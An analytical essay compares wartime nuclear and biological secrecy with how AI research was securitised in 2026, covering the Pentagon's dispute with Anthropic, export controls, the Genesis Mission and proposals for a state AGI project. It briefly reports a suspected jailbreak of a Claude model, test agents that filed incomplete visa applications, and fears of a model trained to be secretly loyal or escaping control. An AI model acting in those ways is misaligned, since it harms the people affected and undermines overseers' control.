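Before Hiroshima, the Army had a sound reason to keep Szilard's petition secret, because it revealed that the bomb existed. That reason no longer applied after the bombing, and Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. When Szilard asked why, an officer replied, in a letter also stamped secret, that readers might conclude that dissension in the project had slowed the work. The Army did not declassify the petition until 1958.

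Censors removed passages from the Franck Report before it was published in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that some cuts hid technical matters, such as American interest in thorium, while others were purely political. One sentence was inked over so heavily that he needed the original to read it, and he is still unsure of one word. The sentence seems to say that an unannounced attack might lead other nations to regard the United States as "a nascent Germany".

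### Was Japan reason enough to continue?

The United States was still at war when Germany dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's history notes that one firebomb raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed nearly 100,000 people, and that American planners had set 1 November for the invasion of Japan. Anyone who thought the bomb might end the war sooner had a strong reason to finish building it. By late 1944 the plants were built and most of the money was spent.

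Over lunch on 31 May, the Interim Committee considered a demonstration of the bomb. Its members raised serious objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. A public debate might well have ended the same way, since 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing in a Gallup poll that August, although by then the bomb seemed to have won the war.

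Secrecy let the programme's purpose change without anyone having to defend the new one, though it probably did not prevent the United States from stopping. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany, so at least one senior official had considered how a change of target would affect the work. In an open programme, a legislator or a newspaper would surely have raised that question again when Germany surrendered. The scientists who did raise it were thinking mostly about the arms race that would follow, and a committee trying to end a war was unlikely to give that concern much weight unless someone insisted.

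### Experiments on patients

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it, which the project needed to know to protect its own workers. In December 1946, one of its medical officers recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because releasing it would reveal nothing that the classification rules protected.

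The new Atomic Energy Commission refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) that President Clinton later appointed, quotes a declassification officer who warned in February 1947 of a "devastating lawsuit". On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood ordered the commission to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such work secret (Deseret News, *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy*, 1994).

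The same month, the commission's general manager ruled that experiments on patients must offer some hope of benefit and have the patient's consent. Officials then used this rule to decide which old experiments they could declassify, so those that had broken it, such as the plutonium injections, stayed secret.

Some of the scientists involved wanted the reports released. In July 1947 Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne, a laboratory near Chicago, passed on her directors' view that release would not harm the national interest. One of those directors, J. J. Nickson, was an author of the report on the injections. He had evidently helped to inject patients with plutonium, though he also objected to the way his government planned to use the bomb. He had sat on Franck's committee and, like Young, signed Szilard's petition.

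The commission's main report on the injections became the basis for plutonium safety rules, but the public could not get it until 1971. Researchers re-examined some of the survivors two years later and still did not tell them what they had been injected with. Most of the patients had died before the full story became public in the 1990s.

Hiding the consent rule may have harmed people other than those already injected. ACHRE found that the commission had given its 1947 requirements very little circulation, even among its own researchers, so a doctor running a later experiment might never have heard that he was supposed to get written consent. Officials also considered public relations when deciding whether to release information that workers could have used. Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) reports that in 1948 officials resisted releasing a study partly because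 unions might use it to demand extra-hazardous pay.

Secrecy also made people trust the government less. ACHRE spent eighteen months looking for physical harm, and heard from people who lived downwind of nuclear tests and no longer believed what officials told them about their exposure. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to be honest, though that can't be true in every case.

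### The explosion at Mayak

The Soviet plutonium works at Ozersk, later called Mayak, kept its liquid waste in underground steel tanks. The waste was radioactive enough to heat itself, so the tanks needed constant cooling. In one tank the cooling failed and the liquid boiled away. On 29 September 1957 the dried salts exploded, releasing about 20 million curies of radioactive material. Roughly nine-tenths fell near the plant, and the wind carried the rest some 300 kilometres north-east.

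The authorities moved some 1,100 people out of the worst-hit villages within about ten days. Nearly 10,000 others, in less contaminated places, waited eight months or more, and the last of them left almost two years after the explosion. Officials destroyed crops and livestock without giving the real reason. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights.

Less than two weeks later, a plutonium-producing reactor caught fire at Windscale in Britain. The British government withheld the full report of its inquiry until 1988, but within days of the fire it had publicly banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, because the fire had spread radioactive iodine, which cows pass into their milk. It could do this without publishing the reactor's design, and Soviet officials could likewise have told farmers which food to avoid without revealing how much plutonium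 Mayak made.

It is unclear how many illnesses a warning would have prevented. Estimates of deaths from the explosion vary widely, and the plant had also been dumping waste into the Techa river since 1949, exposing tens of thousands of people downstream. The clearest harm that secrecy added was that villagers unknowingly ate contaminated food.

The Soviet government admitted the explosion only in 1989, nearly thirty-two years later. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew. The chairman of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then found Soviet papers on how radioactive strontium spreads through lakes, plants and animals. The papers omitted the source of the contamination, but the area studied was too large for a deliberate experiment. As with Georgy Flerov and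 the missing fission papers, a specialist could work out what censors had removed. The CIA had also known of an accident for years without disclosing it, so engineers elsewhere who stored similar waste had no chance to learn from it.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a plume of anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records.

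Local doctors did not know what they were treating until 10 April, when the pathologist Faina Abramova recognised anthrax at an autopsy. The delay mattered because antibiotics usually prevent the disease if people take them before they feel ill, and inhaled spores can lie in the lungs for weeks. Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after the release, so a warning on the first day could have saved many of them. The laboratory's staff may not have realised at once that spores had escaped, but the state kept lying long after it knew.

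Abramova and a colleague, Lev Grinberg, hid from the KGB tissue samples and notes that later showed the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team also mapped where people had been on 2 April and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson had thought the meat story plausible in the 1980s, after talking to Soviet officials. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, admitted military responsibility in 1992.

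The laboratory belonged to a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, although in 1975 the Soviet Union had ratified a treaty banning such weapons. Much of the programme worked behind Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the accident led the government to move anthrax production to Kazakhstan, where he helped develop a more powerful version.

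Alibek and his colleagues believed that the United States had a secret programme too, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969. The belief lasted more than twenty years among people who had strong professional reasons to test it. Alibek visited American sites in December 1991 and saw that they were no longer making weapons. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report of an active programme, and he resigned.

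In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway in Utah, where the Army had been testing nerve gas. The Army denied responsibility, but ranchers could see the dead animals, reporters came and Congress held hearings, which nobody in Sverdlovsk could have done. The scandal helped bring about the review that ended with Nixon giving up biological weapons, although his advisers' doubts that the weapons were much use also contributed to the decision.

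### Does secrecy protect people from dangerous knowledge?

Defenders of secrecy can point out that Sverdlovsk also shows how dangerous biological knowledge is. A tiny quantity of spores, released by accident, killed dozens of people. If the laboratory had published how it dried and milled them, someone could have used the method to kill more people deliberately.

That is a good argument for hiding recipes, meaning instructions that an attacker could follow and that most potential victims could not use to defend themselves. Bomb designs are recipes in this sense, and the detailed results of a classified test of whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon might be too. Even with this definition, it is hard to decide what to hide. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of how researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months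 later, after seeing revised papers, it recommended publishing both, partly because the work might help scientists watch for dangerous strains.

The argument does not apply well to warnings. News that her crops were contaminated would have been useful to a villager near Mayak but of little use to an American general. The same is true of what was in a patient's bones, which he had a right to know, and of the danger of water around enriched uranium, which Feynman explained at Oak Ridge.

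Some facts are both a warning and a military secret. Telling doctors in Sverdlovsk to treat people for inhaled anthrax would have exposed the weapons programme, but that programme breached a treaty, and the public had no interest in protecting it. Szilard's petition is a better example, because publishing it in July 1945 might have helped Japan. Three weeks later that was no longer possible, and the censors needed a new reason to keep the petition secret.

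Officials can also let critics review secret work. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission set up a committee of cleared scientists under Edward Teller to review the safety of its reactors. The committee objected so often that people called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention, and it helped persuade the commission to put its experimental reactors in a remote part of Idaho. In 1947 the commission was also hiding the plutonium injections, which Teller's committee had no authority to examine.

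## How far has AI research been securitised?

No American law makes AI research secret, and private companies still do most of the work on the leading models. But in 2026 the US government blacklisted one leading AI company as a military supplier, issued an order that led the same company to take its two newest models offline, and asked a second company to delay a launch.

The table gives rough scores, as of early December 2026, for the four components of earlier programmes. Its last column covers a secret Chinese project to build machines that make advanced chips. That project is not AI research, but AI depends on such chips.

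| Component | American AI companies | Chinese AI companies | China's chip-machine project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | High for methods, mostly by the companies' own choice | Mixed: several publish methods and whole models | Near total |
| Money | Very large, mostly private | Large, private and state | Large, state-backed |
| State command | Partial: officials have held up releases but do not choose the research | Partial | Strong |
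| Control over people | Weak, with one brief exception | Moderate: some limits on travel | Strong |

### Secrecy that companies chose

Like American physicists in 1940, AI companies began withholding their methods before any government asked them to, though the companies also had commercial reasons. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and rivals used it too, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

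Stanford researchers who score AI companies on how much they disclose gave them an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions between the two years, which may explain part of the drop.

Trade secrets of this kind leak more easily than classified information. California, home to most of the leading American firms, does not enforce most agreements barring staff from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves to a rival must leave her documents behind, but she will still remember which approaches failed.

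In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It had claimed that the model could find severe security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly thirty years. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company feared misuse and gave access only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

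Giving some defenders a head start was a reasonable compromise, because defenders can repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. Gregory Breit's panel had similarly let withheld uranium papers circulate among a few researchers. But Breit worked through a national scientific body, whereas Anthropic chose the recipients itself.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by giving scientists AI, supercomputers and better data. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, runs it.

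The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that in its first year the mission started 297 research projects across 369 institutions and brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge. A call for proposals worth $293 million drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. These figures measure activity, and it is too early to tell whether research has become more productive.

The Genesis Mission is small compared with the Manhattan Project, which it is supposed to resemble. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of national output in its peak year, equivalent to about $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around fifteen federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion (the Department of Energy counts twenty agencies). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion,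 mostly in computing and access to their models.

Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November included about $468 million for Genesis-related work. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the mission's director, Darío Gil, has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research money to it. Groves faced no such questions in 1944, when congressional leaders gave the War Department a blank cheque. The comparison somewhat supports the idea that secrecy protected his budget, although he also had a world war to justify the expense.

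Much of Genesis is open. Research teams typically own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Gil also talks of sharing Genesis tools with collaborators worldwide. *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* describes software from the programme that anyone can use. Some projects concern national security and are presumably less open.

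The largest sums are private. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. If they spend it all, the average of $125 billion a year would be close to the Manhattan Project's peak spending as a share of the economy.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In early 2026 Claude was the only AI model running on the American military's classified systems. Anthropic's contract terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

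Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing its own sources, reports the same two threats.

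The Defense Production Act, an early Cold War law, lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim this time was to force Anthropic to adapt its model, Claude, to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. A consultant thought the company could argue in court that the law covers products a firm already sells commercially, and that Claude's military version was custom work.

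The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was too risky for the military's suppliers to use, while under the other the government would force Anthropic to supply it. Before the meeting, a defence official had told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now".

Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth made the supply-chain designation instead. On 6 March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

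In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company under the first law. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the two rulings can coexist. The first law requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, but the appeals court held that the second requires only a reasonable fear that the product might fail the military. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a bad motive.

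Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court excused the lack of a fuller hearing because national security was urgent, and pointed out that a war with Iran began days after the dispute. This comes close to the textbook definition of securitisation, in which a threat justifies setting normal procedure aside. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials argued in October that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found the reasons afterwards. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

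The designation is a powerful way to punish a supplier, and other AI companies will have noticed, but it gives the Pentagon no say over what Anthropic trains. Forcing the company to build a model without safeguards would have come much closer to state command of research, but Hegseth did not go through with it.

### A voluntary review with a classified test

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies sixty days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

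Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they may choose together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it will miss dangerous models if important developers stay out or if the NSA defines the category too narrowly. The report also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract spies and hackers.

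There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. Detailed results might show an attacker what to try, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, since a company needs to know roughly where it lies. Martin Hellman had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when the NSA objected to research on codes but would not tell him which subjects to avoid. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much those groups learn.

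The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. That reassured companies, but it does not forbid licensing. Congress could still create a licence, and officials could still restrict a model under other laws, as they did ten days later.

### The export-control order of 12 June

That week Anthropic had launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, built on the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed risky requests about computer security or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards removed and went to fewer users.

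On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 Following US Export Control Directive*. Export controls normally stop companies from shipping goods such as advanced chips abroad. But American law can also treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, so the same controls could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

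Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, including its American customers, but left its older models running. It presumably had no quick way to sort millions of users by nationality. Many customers had also built the models into their own software, where a foreign employee might use them without knowing it.

The National Law Review reports the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls it the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to such models.

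The government seems to have worried that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said officials gave it only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. That may be right, but Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had information it did not share.

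On 26 June Anthropic said it could supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and the company planned to start restoring access the next day, CNA reports. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He was claiming to have approved a model, although the June order on AI had avoided creating a power to do so.

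For eighteen days in 2026, the state used nationality to decide who could work with a private company's best models. The closest precedent came in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee in charge of uranium. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2026 order ended too soon to do much harm to research.

A long ban would be different. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates will have since become American citizens. Others may remember the China Initiative, and a second order aimed at foreigners could help persuade them to leave.

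### Asking companies to wait

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". By 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

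No statute required OpenAI to wait. But any company considering refusal had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products overnight, so it is hard to say how voluntary compliance with such requests is.

The government has also kept its side of these talks secret. In early August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and legislators were complaining of an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker (2026), *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). This could be harder for Congress to oversee than ordinary classification, because a classified programme usually has written rules about who may know what, whereas a private understanding between officials and a company may leave little to inspect.

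### The Super Intelligence Force

At the White House on 29 September, the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Five days later he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he has told officials to call "super intelligence". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

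The Force's charter is known mainly through press reports. According to Hindustan Times, it names three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Force is to study risks to banking, energy, water and much else, along with civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. It has 120 days to report to Trump, until about 1 February 2027 if the count began on 4 October.

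Choosing a spy chief makes more sense if the main fear is foreign theft than if the main task is consumer protection. Clayton has talked about both. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", after AI agents had caused several incidents over the summer. In one of them, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted twenty incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Mandatory reporting of such incidents would be fairly normal regulation, and could make the field more open if the government published the reports.

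After the Force's first meeting, Clayton warned of commercial and state-sponsored espionage and mentioned a case at OpenAI. The FBI had arrested an employee, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Asianet Newsable reports that investigators found it plugged in behind a television and concealed in toilet paper. According to the criminal complaint, people used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government. The man has not been convicted, and Clayton did not say that a state was behind the case.

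The allegation suggests that AI companies are now worth bugging, and that their own staff may be able to do it. Companies could respond with background checks and by telling each worker less, without any order from the state. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that foreigners are the main danger, since two of the three best-known spies at Los Alamos were born in New York.

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations and prosecutions, particularly over misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

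### China

China has put more pressure on AI researchers themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had strongly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, but had not formally banned it. Officials feared that the travellers might give away secrets or be detained by the Americans. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI firm, was holding some employees' passports.

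Yet DeepSeek publishes more about its work than most American rivals. Anyone can download the weights of its main models (the numbers a model learns in training). In September 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* describing how they had trained one of these models. A DeepSeek researcher may be free to publish a method but not to travel to California to explain it, while American counterparts can usually travel but not publish their methods.

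China's chip project is much closer to the Manhattan Project. The most advanced AI chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of such a machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen.

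Some recruits worked under false names, as Niels Bohr did when he visited Los Alamos as "Nicholas Baker". Managers kept teams apart, and some staff slept on site during the working week. The machine could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

These details come from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the project can inspect the machine. If they are accurate, the project resembles Britain's bomb programme after 1946, when losing access to American technology gave the country a stronger reason to develop its own. It also shows the limits of copying, as in the Soviet case, because the engineers knew how ASML's machines worked but still struggled to get lenses and mirrors that were precise enough.

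### What is still open and private

Universities still publish AI research without asking permission, and companies in several countries release models for anyone to download. American officials are uneasy about this. Clayton has warned that people can use open models for "nefarious" purposes, but neither the June order nor the September accord forbids releasing them.

People at the American companies can also still talk about their work. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei then confirmed part of the story, including a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model. By contrast, when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, security officers forbade him to tell even his colleagues why.

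On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. IBM and the NSA had kept an earlier code-breaking discovery secret for some sixteen years, whereas Anthropic disclosed this one but withheld the models.

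The same day, leaders of the main AI companies called for binding limits on their own work (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reprinting Axios). Amodei proposed that Congress consider mandatory audits, evaluators based inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

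These proposals use the language of existential threat, but most would rely on ordinary legislation and more outside scrutiny, nearly the reverse of what Groves wanted. They would still greatly increase state command, since a government that can block training can also decide which research goes ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies could afford to comply. By early December Congress had passed none of the proposals.

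## What do the precedents suggest for a state-run AI programme?

The heads of the main AI companies called for binding limits in November 2026, but they still expected private firms to do the research. Others want the government to run the research itself, own some or all of the companies, or ban the work.

### A single secret project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state-run AI programme. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers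 to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might stay private and work for the Pentagon, as Boeing does. He said he was mainly describing what would happen, though he also called the project the only sane option.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. By February 2025 the Secretary of Energy was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, conducted in the year to April 2025, about how such a project could work. It concludes that the project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start, and that the project should help to disrupt similar ones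 abroad.

As far as outsiders can tell, no such project existed by early December 2026. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he was right that security officials would become much more involved. But the companies have not merged, and Congress, which he expected to spend trillions, has refused the Department of Energy's AI office $1.2 billion. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists his warning that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public evidence does not settle whether he was right.

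Other forecasters were more sceptical. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) reports on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who doubted that the government could manage AI development directly when the talent was in private companies. The economist Sebastien Laye, who wrote the article, proposed copying the vaccine programme instead, with officials setting targets, coordinating computing power and protecting the companies from spies while the companies built the models. He was "certain" that within a year this would produce an AI able to do ten years of AI research in one, but he gave no evidence.

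### Control and ownership

Soft nationalisation means growing state control over private firms without a change of ownership. Officials might put inspectors inside a company, approve its customers or decide whether it may start a large training run. The June export order and the government's request that OpenAI delay a launch were steps in this direction. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people also want the state to hold a "golden share", which would let it veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

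President Trump has also considered ordinary shares. On 5 June 2026, a week before the export order, he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that a partnership "would be a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. A minority stake need not give the government any say over research, but it would give the government a financial reason to regulate the company less strictly.

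The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership, but only if investors lose faith in the AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), they suggest turning the research teams into national laboratories and running the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The laboratories would build open models, and Congress would oversee them. Aschenbrenner's plan would also put the state in charge, but it takes the opposite position on secrecy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would nationalise them without waiting for a crash, because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

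A war programme has been turned into a public service before. During the First World War, the United States began building a dam and factories on the Tennessee River to make an ingredient of explosives. Kim recounts that Congress later rejected Henry Ford's bid for the site, and the site became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity supplier. But electricity is useful to almost anyone and hard to misuse, so it is easier to share than an AI model that can find security flaws.

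### A legal halt

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that level, so the pause would cover every leading model. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills are still in committee.

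During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. A company that found a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale could withdraw the model but not retrain it, unless the bill has an exception that the newspaper does not mention.

### Would one project be safer?

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project, because he believes no private company can hold off a determined foreign intelligence service. Harris and Harris call the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Their sources are mostly anonymous and they have blacked out parts of the report, so readers cannot check much of their evidence. But the worry is reasonable, because companies that compete on speed have little reason to slow down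 for security.

State control would not remove the risk of espionage. Los Alamos had fences, guards and censors, but several spies still stole the design of the bomb. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a merged project would have more money for security and fewer systems to protect. But it would be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it sooner. The government could instead impose strict security on several companies. Aschenbrenner has a good argument for involving the intelligence agencies, but it does not show that the companies need to merge.

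Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies will cut corners on safety, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead". If it were a year ahead, for instance, it could stop for three months to study a worrying test result. He admits he is not confident that the government would be competent. Forethought replies that regulation could slow the companies down too, and that competitors have good reason to look for faults in each other's systems. A secret project would need to replace that scrutiny. Edward Teller's reactor safety committee shows that critics with security clearances can scrutinise a project well, but only on the subjects officials ask them to review.

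The national rivalry that prompts a project could also make its managers accept more danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, who supposedly would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. That number comes from an interview published in 1959, and Hans Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. The Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence that people in a race used to be more careful.

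### Who would control it?

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine a company's chief executive with final command of nuclear weapons. He would rather rely on courts, elections and the military's habit of refusing illegal orders, which have long restrained American governments. Gibbons also worries about the power of company heads, but she compares it to the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, an authority that makes most Americans uncomfortable. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to the president would not by itself divide that power.

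Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would create "an extreme concentration of power". No rival company would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. A small group might also find it easier to train a model to be secretly loyal to them. Forethought stresses that all this is very uncertain. Its *AGI and World Government* is more favourable to state involvement, arguing that if the first AGI project might grow into a world government, a coalition of democracies should lead it under temporary rules.

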